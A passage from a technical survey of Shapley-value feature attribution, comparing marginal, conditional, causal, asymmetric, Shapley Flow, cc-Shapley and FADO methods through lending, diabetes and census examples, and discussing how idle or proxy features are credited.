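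The marginal rule does not help someone who wants to know the effect of moving an applicant to another area, rather than just changing the postcode entered for her. Causal Shapley values, which use a causal graph of the real-world features, may be more suitable.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with the conditional rule. Because conditional expectations are hard to compute, they approximated them with marginal ones, and justified this by assuming that the features were independent. Janzing and colleagues conclude from their argument that SHAP should have been defined with marginal expectations, so estimating the conditional ones more accurately would make the explanations worse.

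### The off-distribution objection

Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland had been working on that kind of estimate, as had Christopher Frye and colleagues, who object that the marginal rule queries the model on inputs outside the data distribution. In the example above, when x₂ = 1 is revealed and x₁ is not, the marginal rule averages f(0, 1) and f(1, 1), but (0, 1) never occurs. The conditional rule only ever uses f(0, 0) and f(1, 1).

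Comparing f = x₁ with a second model, g = x₂, shows how much depends on these impossible inputs. The two models agree on all the data but ignore different features, like the earlier lending models, one of which used only income and the other only postcode.

We can be more general. Take any model that returns 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), and let it return a at (0, 1) and b at (1, 0). Its marginal Shapley values at (1, 1) work out as

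$$\phi_1 = \frac{1 + b - a}{4}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{1 + a - b}{4}.$$

All the models in this table fit the data perfectly:

| Model | Output at (0, 1) | Output at (1, 0) | Marginal score of x₁ | Marginal score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x₁ AND x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| One with a strange value at (0, 1) | 5 | 0 | −1 | 3/2 |

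The conditional scores are ¼ and ¼ in every row. The marginal scores vary from model to model entirely because of two inputs that will never occur if the features continue to match.

Calculated features, such as the debt-to-income ratio, cause the same problem as the extreme case of two features that agree perfectly. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset with X₁, X₂ and their product X₃ = X₁X₂. If X₁ and X₂ are revealed and X₃ is not, the marginal rule fills in X₃ with a value from another row, which almost never equals X₁X₂.

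A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Dylan Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the unrealistic ones that a common version of SHAP generates. The resulting explanations made the models look fair.

A reasonable defense of the marginal rule is that f and g are different programs, and the difference would matter as soon as the features stopped agreeing, perhaps because the lender moved into a new region. An auditor who wants to know what would happen then needs a method that distinguishes them. But if the population will not change, it is hard to see why an applicant's explanation should depend on the model's response to an application that cannot exist. Later writers describe the dispute as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data.

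### Idleness depends on training

So far the models have simply been given, with one feature exactly idle. Training will not often produce such a model when two features are identical. Consider a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ that has to predict a target y equal to x₁, and suppose we train it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. For squared error, the gradients are

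$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = 2\,\mathbb{E}[(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 - y)\,x_1], \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = 2\,\mathbb{E}[(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 - y)\,x_2].$$

Since x₁ always equals x₂, the two gradients are equal at every step, so weights that both start at zero stay equal. Training ends when they sum to 1. The learned model is (x₁ + x₂)/2, in which neither feature is idle, and the conditional and marginal values are both ¼ for each feature.

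With other starting points, the difference between the weights never changes. If w₁ starts at 0.1 and w₂ at 0, they end at 0.55 and 0.45. x₂ ends up idle only if w₁ starts exactly 1 above w₂.

When the features are very similar but not identical, gradient descent eventually finds w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, but may take a long time. If both features have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the sum of the weights approaches its final value at a rate proportional to 1 + ρ, and the difference between them does so at a rate proportional to 1 − ρ. With a correlation of 0.99, the difference takes about 199 times as long to converge as the sum. Anyone who stops training as soon as the predictions look good will probably leave some weight on x₂.

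Other training methods handle correlated features differently. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, describe decision trees trained on two identical features. Both features are equally useful at a branch, so the software has to break the tie. If it does so at random, a forest of many trees will use both. In one of their simulations, by contrast, the lasso, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, gave weight to only one feature in each highly correlated pair. So even when it is true that a model ignores postcode, this may reflect the training procedure more than anything about postcode.

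### A dilemma over indirect influence

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the rules a "catch-22". They ask whether a feature with *no interventional effect*, their term for a causally idle one, is really an input to the model, since one could write a function without it that gives identical outputs. But if the feature is a proxy for something the model does use, some researchers would want to know.

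They cite as an example Adler and colleagues, who say a feature has indirect influence if one can predict it from the other features. Measuring this influence might reveal that a model uses a proxy for race, as in redlining, where lenders refused to serve certain neighbourhoods. Conditional values can detect such influence. Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly, however, consider it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect on the output, and they show that marginal methods never do so.

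The exact conditional rule requires a separate distribution for each set of revealed features, so 2^d distributions for d features. Someone has to model these distributions, and the model being explained may contain little information about them. For example, the original version of TreeSHAP, a fast method for decision trees, estimates conditional expectations from the number of training examples that reach each branch. The trees contain no information about features they never use, so, as Kumar and colleagues point out, TreeSHAP is not set up to give those features any credit. Although TreeSHAP is a conditional method, it can therefore treat idle features as a marginal method would.

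Conditional scores also depend on which features we include. Kumar and colleagues derive formulas for what happens when a dataset contains an exact copy of one feature, and we can apply them to the applicant with a steady job and a guarantor. Originally, the job scored 0.15 and the guarantor 0.45. Now suppose that the form asks about the guarantor twice, in two boxes that always agree. The job makes its smaller contribution of 0.1 only if it comes before both boxes, which happens in a third of all orders. Otherwise, it contributes 0.2. So:

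- job: ⅓ × 0.1 + ⅔ × 0.2 ≈ 0.167
- each guarantor box: ⅓ × 0.4 + ⅙ × 0.5 ≈ 0.217

The two boxes together score 0.433, slightly less than the single box did, and the job scores slightly more. With more and more copies, the job's score would approach 0.20. These changes occur even though the model's output stays the same for every applicant and the job is not correlated with the guarantor. Kumar and colleagues observe that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could produce different results because one included a perfect proxy for a sensitive feature and the other left it out. Marginal values avoid this problem if the model does not use the extra box, because that box scores zero and the other scores stay at 0.15 and 0.45.

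The marginal rule can evaluate a model off-distribution, on unusual combinations of feature values, which leads Kumar and colleagues to call intervening on some of a model's features "inherently misleading". That seems too sweeping, because the rule produces no unusual combinations when the features are independent or when realistic data cover every combination of values.

### Restricting the marginal rule to realistic inputs

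Two of the authors who had argued for the marginal rule later helped to develop a compromise. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose choosing a region Z of realistic inputs and defining

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in Z].$$

In practice, we fill in the unrevealed features using the marginal rule, discard every combination outside Z, and average the model's output over the rest. A second trained model can identify which combinations are realistic.

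The main advantage is robustness. If two models differ by at most δ everywhere in Z, the value of each set S also differs by at most δ, however much the models differ outside Z. Taufiq and colleagues prove that, among rules that average the output over some distribution and have this kind of guarantee, theirs uses a distribution as close as possible to the unrestricted interventional one.

The main disadvantage is that an idle feature may no longer score zero. Taufiq and colleagues can guarantee a zero only if Z is a product set, which means that the allowed values of each feature do not depend on the values of the others. Strong correlations usually prevent this. In the example with two features that always agree, the realistic region contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1). Once x₂ = 1 is revealed, only (1, 1) remains, so the expected output is 1 and both features score ¼, as under the conditional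 rule.

The results are better when the correlation is less extreme. Taufiq and colleagues tested the model f = x₁ on 500 points, with a correlation of 0.85 between x₁ and x₂. They recorded how often each method gave the idle feature x₂ a larger absolute score than x₁. They then altered the model so that it depended strongly on x₂ outside a region containing 99.9 per cent of the data.

| Method | x₂ ranked first, original model | x₂ ranked first, altered model |
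|---|---|---|
| Interventional rule, unrestricted | Never | More than 50% of points |
| Interventional rule, restricted to realistic inputs | 4% | About 10% |
| Conditional rule | More than 30% | More than 10% |

They also repeated Slack's attack on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. Their classifier used only race on realistic inputs and only two made-up columns, both correlated with race, on unrealistic ones. Marginal values ranked one of the made-up columns first more often than race because of the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs. Conditional values did the same because of the correlation. With the restricted rule, race came first for most defendants and the made-up columns never did.

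Taufiq and colleagues defend the occasional non-zero score for an idle feature. They argue that if Z depends on feature i, we can define a function h that equals f inside Z and 0 outside it. Since h depends on i but is indistinguishable from f on realistic inputs, a zero for i would be misleading. The argument is consistent, but it gives up the original idea of an idle feature, because f and h are different functions and i is idle only in f. Users can adjust the size of Z to decide how much of that idea to keep. A larger Z brings the scores closer to ordinary interventional ones, while a smaller Z gives more protection against odd behaviour at the edges of the data.

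### Features that are idle for one input

A feature may also be idle for one applicant and important for another. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) study such cases with logic instead of averages. They look for minimal sets of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to at least one such set, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

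This definition also works in cases of overdetermination. If either a steady job or a guarantor is enough for approval and an applicant has both, each forms a minimal set by itself, so both are relevant.

Marques-Silva and Huang's main example has four yes-or-no features. The output is 1 if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1. We could read this as a lender's rule to send a reminder if the applicant is not an existing customer (x₁ = 0) and exactly one of her three documents is missing. A new customer with no documents missing, for whom all four features are 0, gets no reminder, and neither do existing customers with complete paperwork. For her, x₁ is irrelevant, but changing any one of the other three features would trigger a reminder.

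The irrelevant feature, x₁, however, has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms. With all 16 inputs equally likely, x₁ scores 0.1719 and the other three features score −0.1198 each. Only new customers get reminders, so learning that she is a new customer before we know anything about her documents raises the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8. Her customer status adds nothing once we know that her documents are complete, but the Shapley value averages over both situations.

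The features in this result are independent, so correlation doesn't cause it. The conditional and marginal rules are then identical, so choosing between them can't help.

Marques-Silva and Huang found that such cases are common when they checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 99.67 per cent of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero Shapley score for at least one input. In 61.72 per cent, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for some input, and in 11.90 per cent, a relevant feature scored zero. They conclude that the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability is "fundamentally flawed".

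These results are a good reason not to read a Shapley value as an answer to "would changing this feature have changed my result?" A feature that is idle everywhere always has a marginal Shapley value of zero, so the results don't show that marginal values mistreat such features. It is also debatable whether x₁ deserves no credit in the reminder example, because Shapley values explain the difference between one output and the average, and being a new customer makes a reminder more likely on average. The minimal set is a better explanation for a user who only wants to know what guaranteed the output.

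### Several definitions of irrelevance

Raskutti and colleagues suggest that researchers define what makes a feature irrelevant before they choose a method. They call each definition a notion of *null importance*, by analogy with the null hypothesis in statistics. The table applies their main definitions to postcode in the lending example.

| Notion | A feature is irrelevant if | Is postcode irrelevant? |
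|---|---|---|
| Functional, global | The model's output never depends on it | Yes |
| Functional, local | The output does not depend on it near a particular input | Yes, for every applicant |
| Marginal statistical | It is independent of the target | No, if northerners repay more often |
| Conditional statistical | It is independent of the target once we know all the other features | Only if it adds no information about repayment to what we know from income |
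| Risk-based | The best model of some chosen type predicts equally well without it | Depends on the type of model |
| Causal | Setting it would not change the distribution of the target | Only if moving somebody would not affect repayment |

"Marginal" here refers to the relationship between one feature and the target. It has no special connection with marginal Shapley values. "Causally idle", as used so far, corresponds to the global functional notion.

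Demographic parity, one definition of fairness, requires a model's predictions to be independent of a protected attribute. This is the marginal statistical notion applied to the model's output instead of the target. A model can therefore ignore an attribute and still violate demographic parity, just as the lending model ignores postcode but scores northerners higher on average.

Raskutti and colleagues prove that the marginal statistical and causal notions agree if an experimenter assigns the feature at random, because the feature then shares no causes with the target. They also prove that the risk-based and conditional notions agree if the chosen type of model can represent the true relationship and the measure of error rewards getting the whole distribution right. These two notions can differ when the type of model is too simple. For example, let X₁ be uniform between −1 and 1, let X₂ =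 X₁², and let the target equal X₂. X₂ adds no information once X₁ is known, but a linear model still needs it because it cannot square X₁.

If a feature is independent of all the others, conditional irrelevance implies marginal irrelevance, but the converse can fail. For example, if the target is 1 when exactly one of two independent fair coins lands heads, each coin is marginally irrelevant to the target, but the two together determine it.

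The most useful of these results for idle correlates is that the functional and conditional notions agree if the target is an exact function of the features, that function is smooth enough, and the other features never completely determine the one in question. Repayment is not an exact function of income and postcode, but the model's output is an exact function of its features, so the first condition holds automatically if we take that output as the target. The main remaining requirement is that no feature is completely determined by the others.

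The model (x₁ + x₂)/2 shows why this requirement is necessary. If the two features are always equal, each is conditionally irrelevant, because the other alone determines the output. But neither is functionally irrelevant, because changing one alone would change the output. In simulations with pairs of near-copies, both of which affected the target, Raskutti and colleagues found that methods sensitive to the function itself gave both features in each pair high scores. A method that measures how much the predictions worsen when one feature is missing gave both very low scores.

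Even when the conditions hold, the agreement covers only combinations of feature values that can occur in the data. If no southerner in the population earns more than 150, postcode might add no information about the score for anyone in that population. The model could still treat the first southerner who earns 160 differently from a northerner with the same income.

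## Attribution methods that use a causal graph of the data

Researchers need a causal graph of the real-world features to score the effect of actually moving an applicant rather than just editing her form. With this graph, a feature that the model doesn't use can have a nonzero score if it influences a feature that the model does use.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep the Shapley formula and change only the rule for filling in unrevealed features:

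$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

We set the features in S to the applicant's values by intervention, let everything they affect change in response, and average the model's output. Heskes and colleagues intervene on the features themselves, whereas Janzing and colleagues intervene on the program's inputs.

For the earlier model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ at the input (1, 1), with two features that always agree, the graph matters only when we reveal x₂ alone. The expected output is then the average value of X₁ after we set X₂ to 1. If X₂ causes X₁, then X₁ also becomes 1. If X₁ causes X₂, or a common cause drives both, the intervention cuts the arrow into X₂, so X₁ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

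| Causal graph | Expected output with only x₂ revealed | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₂ causes X₁ | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| X₁ causes X₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A common cause drives both | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Every row has the same program and the same data, in which half of the cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The program and data therefore can't determine whether x₂ should score ¼ or 0, so the graph has to come from another source.

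Heskes and colleagues also allow features to influence each other, as obesity and sleep apnoea may do. They prove that causal Shapley values equal marginal ones if every correlation in the data comes from hidden common causes, and equal conditional ones if every correlation comes from mutual influence. So anyone who interprets marginal or conditional values as effects of real-world interventions is assuming something about the causal graph.

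Each causal Shapley value splits into two parts. When we reveal a feature, the model receives the applicant's value for it instead of a random one. The *direct effect* is the resulting change in the average output if the unrevealed features keep their old distribution. The *indirect effect* is the further change when their distribution shifts in response to the intervention. A causally idle feature always has a direct effect of zero. In the first row of the table, the whole ¼ for x₂ is indirect.

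Heskes and colleagues illustrate the method with a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal values are nearly the same for both days and mainly credit temperature. The causal values also credit the season and differ between the two days, because 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December. Heskes and colleagues find this more natural but leave it to future user studies to confirm that practitioners agree.

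### Putting causes first

The ordinary Shapley value gives equal weight to every order in which features can be revealed. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, drop equal weighting and normally use only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. They combine this with the conditional rule.

If X₂ causes X₁ in the example above, x₂ has to come first. The idle feature x₂ then raises the expected output from ½ to 1 and gets all of the credit, a score of ½, while x₁, the only feature the model uses, scores 0. Frye and colleagues intend this, since they argue that when one feature fully determines another, we might want to attribute everything to the cause.

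The method works with only partial knowledge of the causal graph. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000. They assumed only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for about 3 per cent of the model's accuracy. This is because sex predicts several of the later features, including occupation and hours worked.

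The opposite order measures something different. In an artificial admissions dataset, a university admitted 62 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women. The gap arose only because women mostly applied to the more competitive department. When Frye and colleagues revealed the department before gender, the score for gender vanished. In a second dataset, men were also twice as likely as women to have an unrecorded referral that helped them to get in. Gender then received a score even when it was revealed after the department, because it carried information about the missing referral.

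Heskes and colleagues raise two objections, one of which concerns common causes. If a hidden factor drives both features, neither comes first in the causal order, so the asymmetric method uses both orders. The conditional rule then again gives x₂ an attribution of ¼, although setting X₂ would not change X₁. Replacing the conditional rule with interventions fixes this.

Their other objection is that adding an arrow with no effect can make the scores jump. Suppose a model returns 1 if exactly one of two independent coins lands heads. When it returns 1, each coin has a Shapley value of ¼. If we draw an arrow of zero strength from the first coin to the second, the first coin must come first in the ordering. It gives no information about the output by itself, so it scores 0 and the second coin scores ½. Causal Shapley values averaged over both orders stay at ¼.

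### Is an indirect cause idle?

Suppose that the north has better-paid jobs, so postcode influences income. The northern applicant who earns 80 scores 0.20 above the average, and the methods divide that 0.20 as follows:

| Method | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.20 | 0 |
| Causal | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Asymmetric, causes first | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Asymmetric, effects first | 0.20 | 0 |

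*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) argues for crediting indirect causes, using the example of a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery. The model's inputs are the season, rain, a sprinkler and whether the pavement is wet, but its output depends directly only on the last two. Methods that ignore the graph give the season a score of zero, which the paper argues could mislead a user because changing the season would certainly change the output. Heskes and colleagues similarly object that marginal values ignore root causes such as genetic markers.

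But a score of 0.06 for postcode does not confirm that the lender marks down southerners, though an applicant who suspects this would probably think it does. Setting the postcode to north raises the expected score by 0.12, and the causal Shapley value of 0.06 is the average of this effect and the zero that postcode adds once we know the income. Wang and colleagues make the related objection that a feature loses credit simply because one of its causes or effects is also in the graph. Here income drops from 0.20 to 0.14 only because the form asks for a postcode.

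Postcode affects the output, but not directly, so it seems better to report total and direct effects separately. The split into direct and indirect effects does this for each feature. Shapley Flow does it for each arrow in the graph, including the arrows from the features into the model.

To see how this works, let northern jobs pay 24 more than southern ones, and let other circumstances add to or subtract from a person's pay. We can compare our applicant with a southerner who earns the southern average of 48. Their scores differ by 0.32, and the arrows receive:

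- postcode to income: 0.24
- other circumstances to income: 0.08
- income to output: 0.32
- postcode to output: 0

At the start, every arrow carries the southerner's values. The algorithm follows paths from the root causes to the output, switching arrows to our applicant's values as it goes. Whenever the output changes, every arrow on the current path gets credit for the change. Each final score is an average over the possible orders. The credit flowing into income, 0.24 + 0.08, equals the credit flowing out.

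Wang and colleagues prove that their method is the only one that satisfies their extended versions of the Shapley axioms. One of these axioms requires an arrow's score to stay the same wherever we draw the boundary between the model and its inputs. A lender could therefore treat the calculation of a debt-to-income ratio as part of the model or as a step before it, and the arrows outside the model in both cases would keep their scores.

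They tested the method on linear models, for which they could calculate the true direct and indirect effects. One test used survival data on 9,932 people, with 18 measurements each. The mean absolute errors were:

| Method | Direct effects | Indirect effects |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Conditional | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Asymmetric | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Shapley Flow's perfect result confirms that its arithmetic is correct, but the "true" effects came from the same graph that the method used. Wang and colleagues drew that graph themselves and call it an oversimplification. If an arrow in it points the wrong way, Shapley Flow will assign scores to effects that do not exist.

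### Explaining the target with cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe instead use a causal graph to explain the target itself, such as whether a patient has diabetes. Their cc-Shapley values ("cc" is short for "causal context") are designed to prevent *collider bias*. A *collider* is a variable with two arrows pointing into it, and two independent causes of a collider usually become associated once we hold it fixed.

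In the breakfast example, glucose is the collider, because carbohydrates and diabetes both raise it. Among patients with the same high glucose reading, those who ate little are more likely to have diabetes, so ordinary Shapley values make a large breakfast appear to lower the risk.

For the earlier patient who ate 35 units of carbohydrate, neither the breakfast nor the reading of 129 changes the probability of diabetes by itself, but the two together raise it from 15 to 91 per cent. Whichever fact is added second raises the probability by 0.76, so each gets an ordinary Shapley value of 0.38.

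Martin and Haufe's formula observes the feature under study but sets all the others by intervention:

$$\phi_{cc}(X_j) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]\bigr)$$

If a doctor sets the patient's glucose with a drip, the reading no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gives no information about the disease. Carbohydrates therefore score 0. Glucose still scores 0.38, because nothing else in the example influences what a patient eats, so setting the breakfast is equivalent to observing it. The scores now add up to 0.38, although the probability rose by 0.76. Martin and Haufe accept this gap as a consequence of treating the feature under study differently from the rest.

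cc-Shapley provably gives a feature a score of zero if the graph makes it independent of the target. Suppressors in the narrow sense therefore get no credit, even though an accurate model uses them. Idle correlates can still get credit. If postcode affects repayment through income, then cc-Shapley gives postcode half the difference between the northern repayment rate and the overall rate. Postcode gets this score whether or not the lender's model f uses it, because the formula does not contain f.

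Martin and Haufe also calculated the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues for a model of the breakfast data. Large breakfasts again received negative scores, which Martin and Haufe call false. The scores are false as a claim about diabetes, but they describe the model correctly, because raising the carbohydrate entry while keeping glucose the same lowers the model's output. One could add that output to the graph as an effect of all the features, but Martin and Haufe point out that collider bias between the features would remain.

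The main simulation used 3,000 random linear systems, each with eight features and a target. For each system, it estimated how strongly X₁ predicted the target by itself, with X₂ observed, and with X₂ set by intervention. When X₂ acted mostly as a collider, observing it often changed the estimate greatly, while setting it barely changed the estimate. In an artificial diabetes dataset, the ordinary Shapley value for a high body mass index was negative, and the cc-Shapley value was positive.

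They also used measurements of eight proteins to predict the level of one called PKA, which has a slight positive association with another protein, PKC. Ordinary Shapley values gave PKC a mixed or negative score, while cc-Shapley kept the positive sign. This is weaker evidence, because nobody knows the correct scores for real proteins. Agreement with the simple association is reassuring when the graph contains colliders, but it can't be a general standard because some features, such as the two coins, matter only in combination.

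The method requires a known causal graph in which no hidden variable causes two of the recorded ones. It also requires fitting two models for each combination of a feature and a set of other features, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows.

### When nobody knows the graph

*shapr* (2025) describes a package for R and Python that computes causal and asymmetric Shapley values. Users must supply at least a partial causal order. For causal values, they must also specify whether hidden common causes produce the correlations within each group of features with no known order. The lender's application file does not contain this information.

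*Causal discovery* methods try to recover the causal graph from patterns of independence in the data. The PC algorithm, a standard method, begins with a graph that links every pair of variables. It removes a link when the two variables are independent, or become independent once we know some of the others. It then works out what directions it can, starting from colliders, which are variables that two arrows point into. For example, if carbohydrates and diabetes are independent but become associated given glucose, the arrows must point into glucose. With only two correlated features, no such pattern exists, so all three graphs for f = x₁ remain possible.

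A method called LiNGAM can identify the whole graph under stronger assumptions, namely that all relationships are linear, the noise is not Gaussian and there are no hidden common causes. Martin and Haufe used it in their simulation of 3,000 systems, which met these conditions by design. If the noise is Gaussian instead, the direction of an arrow can be impossible to determine even with unlimited data.

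Most of these methods also assume *faithfulness*, which means that variables are independent only when the graph implies it, not because two effects happen to cancel. Haufe and colleagues' suppressor violates this assumption, and an algorithm that tests for independence would report no link between the suppressor and the output.

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, apply causal discovery to a model's predictions. They focus on image classifiers, where the inputs are pixels but people want explanations in terms of features such as fluid in a lung or the colour of a bird's wing. They take images that people have labelled with such features, add the model's prediction as another variable, and learn a causal graph of all the variables. The only background assumption they always impose is that the prediction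 does not cause the features.

Since the labels will never cover everything that matters, they use an algorithm called FCI, which allows for hidden common causes. It can return four results for a feature and the prediction:

- a plain arrow, if the feature is a cause of the prediction
- a two-headed arrow, if it is not a cause but shares a hidden common cause with the prediction
- an arrow with a circle at its tail, if it may be a cause, share a hidden common cause, or both
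- no link, if the two are independent given some of the other labelled features

The two-headed arrow is useful because it marks a feature as merely correlated with the prediction. But the result depends on which variables the data include. If postcode affects income, the link from postcode to the score disappears when the data include income but remains when they don't. For a model with a few inputs that we can edit, changing the postcode and rerunning the model is much easier than causal discovery. Causal discovery is more useful when the feature is not an input and nobody can edit it cleanly.

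We might instead hope that editing the inputs of an accurate model would reveal causes in the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, give conditions under which it does. They consider the average change in the output when somebody switches one feature from 0 to 1 and holds the others fixed. This is non-zero exactly for the direct causes of the target if:

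- the data are faithful to the causal graph
- the model reproduces the true conditional probabilities
- there are no unobserved variables
- no feature is a consequence of the target

Hidden common causes can break this link. Suppose that education raises income but has no other effect on repayment, while diligence, which nobody records, raises both income and repayment. Income is then a collider. Among applicants with the same income, those with less education are probably more diligent, so an accurate model will give them higher scores. Education is therefore not idle in this model, and it looks like a direct cause of repayment even though it affects repayment only through income. Cheng and colleagues show that a simple test of independence from the target can remove some false causes but not cases like this one, which they report were rare in their experiments.

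### FADO

Flaxman and colleagues skip the graph altogether. Their network, FADO, takes a table of data and estimates each feature's *feature intervention effect*, the average change in the target if somebody raised the feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i = +1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i = -1)]$$

FADO then divides this by the standard deviation of the target. Like cc-Shapley, it explains the target without accounting for what a particular model uses.

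FADO is a network trained on artificial tables from 11 families of causal systems, some with hidden common causes. Because the systems are artificial, their true effects can be calculated, and the network learns to predict them. The main version handles 3 to 15 features.

Training with squared error pushes the network towards predicting the average effect over all the systems that could have produced the table, weighted by how common they were in training. This average is correct if the table contains enough information to determine the effect. But suppose moving north raises repayment by ten percentage points under one possible graph and by zero under another, and both were equally common in training. The prediction that minimizes expected squared error is then five points, which is wrong under both graphs.

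Flaxman and colleagues compared FADO with other methods on 500 new five-feature systems of each type. The table gives the correlation between estimated and true effects.

| Method | Linear, Gaussian noise | Linear, non-Gaussian noise | Polynomial | Hidden common causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FADO | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| LiNGAM | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| PC | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
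| FCI | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Correlation with the target | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| SHAP | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

FADO is clearly the best method overall in this comparison, but it had an advantage because it was trained on similar systems. It does worst with Gaussian noise and hidden common causes, where different graphs can fit the same data.

FADO is less reliable at giving zero to features with no effect. Flaxman and colleagues took real features from a study of 4,802 people, simulated outcomes from them, and added decoys whose true effect was zero. Some decoys were proxies, correlated with a real cause. In the linear setting without hidden common causes, FADO gave these proxies an average effect of 0.53 in absolute terms. Plain correlation gave 0.96, but ordinary multiple regression gave 0.01, because the real cause was also in the data. Flaxman and colleagues say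 that FADO reliably zeroes proxies, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. When the decoy was a noisy copy of a hidden common cause, the averages were 0.75 for FADO, 1.04 for correlation and 0.37 for regression.

FADO also failed on data from a real marketing experiment that randomly assigned customers to receive an email. Flaxman and colleagues added a column that was a noisy copy of the outcome. FADO estimated an effect of 1.03 for this column and −0.01 for the email, whose effect it was supposed to recover. SHAP also ranked the copy first. FADO did better across 124 randomised trials without such a column, where its estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trial results. CausalPFN, a similar network designed to estimate treatment effects, reached 0.96.

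In another comparison, do-Shapley, a relative of causal Shapley values that explains the target, had the advantage of the true causal system, while FADO used only the table. FADO was still more accurate on three of the five families of systems, but do-Shapley was more accurate on the two with hidden common causes.

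## Controlled experiments with planted features

Flaxman and colleagues knew that FADO had given their decoys the wrong scores because they had made the decoys themselves. Real datasets don't come with correct scores for comparison. Expert judgment is not enough, according to Haufe and colleagues, because a model may use a pattern that no expert knows about, and the expert would then reject a correct explanation. Researchers therefore *plant* features by generating data, or altering real data, so that they know how each feature relates to the target. They then train a model and compare the attribution scores with these known relationships.

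Planting features in a dataset establishes which ones carry information about the target, but not which ones the model ends up using, because that depends on training. For suppressors and idle correlates, an attribution can therefore be right about association and wrong about use, or the reverse.

### A suppressor with known values

In Haufe and colleagues' example, X₁ = Y − X₂, and the model returns x₁ + x₂, which always equals the target Y. As a numerical example, suppose Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and X₂ is drawn uniformly from the whole numbers from −5 to 5, independently of Y.

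The model needs X₂, even though guesses of Y from X₂ alone are right only half of the time, no better than chance. Guesses from X₁ alone are right 59 per cent of the time, because only extreme values such as X₁ = 6 reveal the answer. With both features, the model is always right.

Now take the case with x₁ = −2 and x₂ = 3, where the output is 1. The expected outputs are:

| Revealed | Conditional rule | Marginal rule |
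|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 0 | −2 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional rule, x₁ = −2 leaves both values of Y equally likely, and x₂ = 3 gives no information about Y. Under the marginal rule, the missing feature averages 0, so the expected output equals the revealed value.

The marginal Shapley values are −2 for x₁ and ½ × (3 − 0) + ½ × (1 − (−2)) = 3 for x₂. The conditional values are ½ for each feature. For x₂, the conditional value is

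$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_2] - \mathbb{E}[Y]\bigr) + \tfrac12\bigl(y - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_1]\bigr).$$

The first bracket is always zero because X₂ is independent of Y, but the second is zero only when x₁ alone determines Y. So both rules assign credit to a feature that carries no information about the target, although the conditional rule assigns less.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derive the same result for a noisier version, in which x₂ correlates with the noise in x₁ but need not equal it. The best linear model then gives x₂ a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight of x₁, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in each feature. With a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, this ratio is −1.01. The suppressor's weight is slightly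 larger in magnitude than that of the only informative feature, so ignoring small scores would not remove it.

They also identify methods that give the suppressor exactly zero, including Pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, and FIRM, which measures how much the average output varies with the feature. Both give X₂ zero here because the output equals Y, which is independent of X₂.

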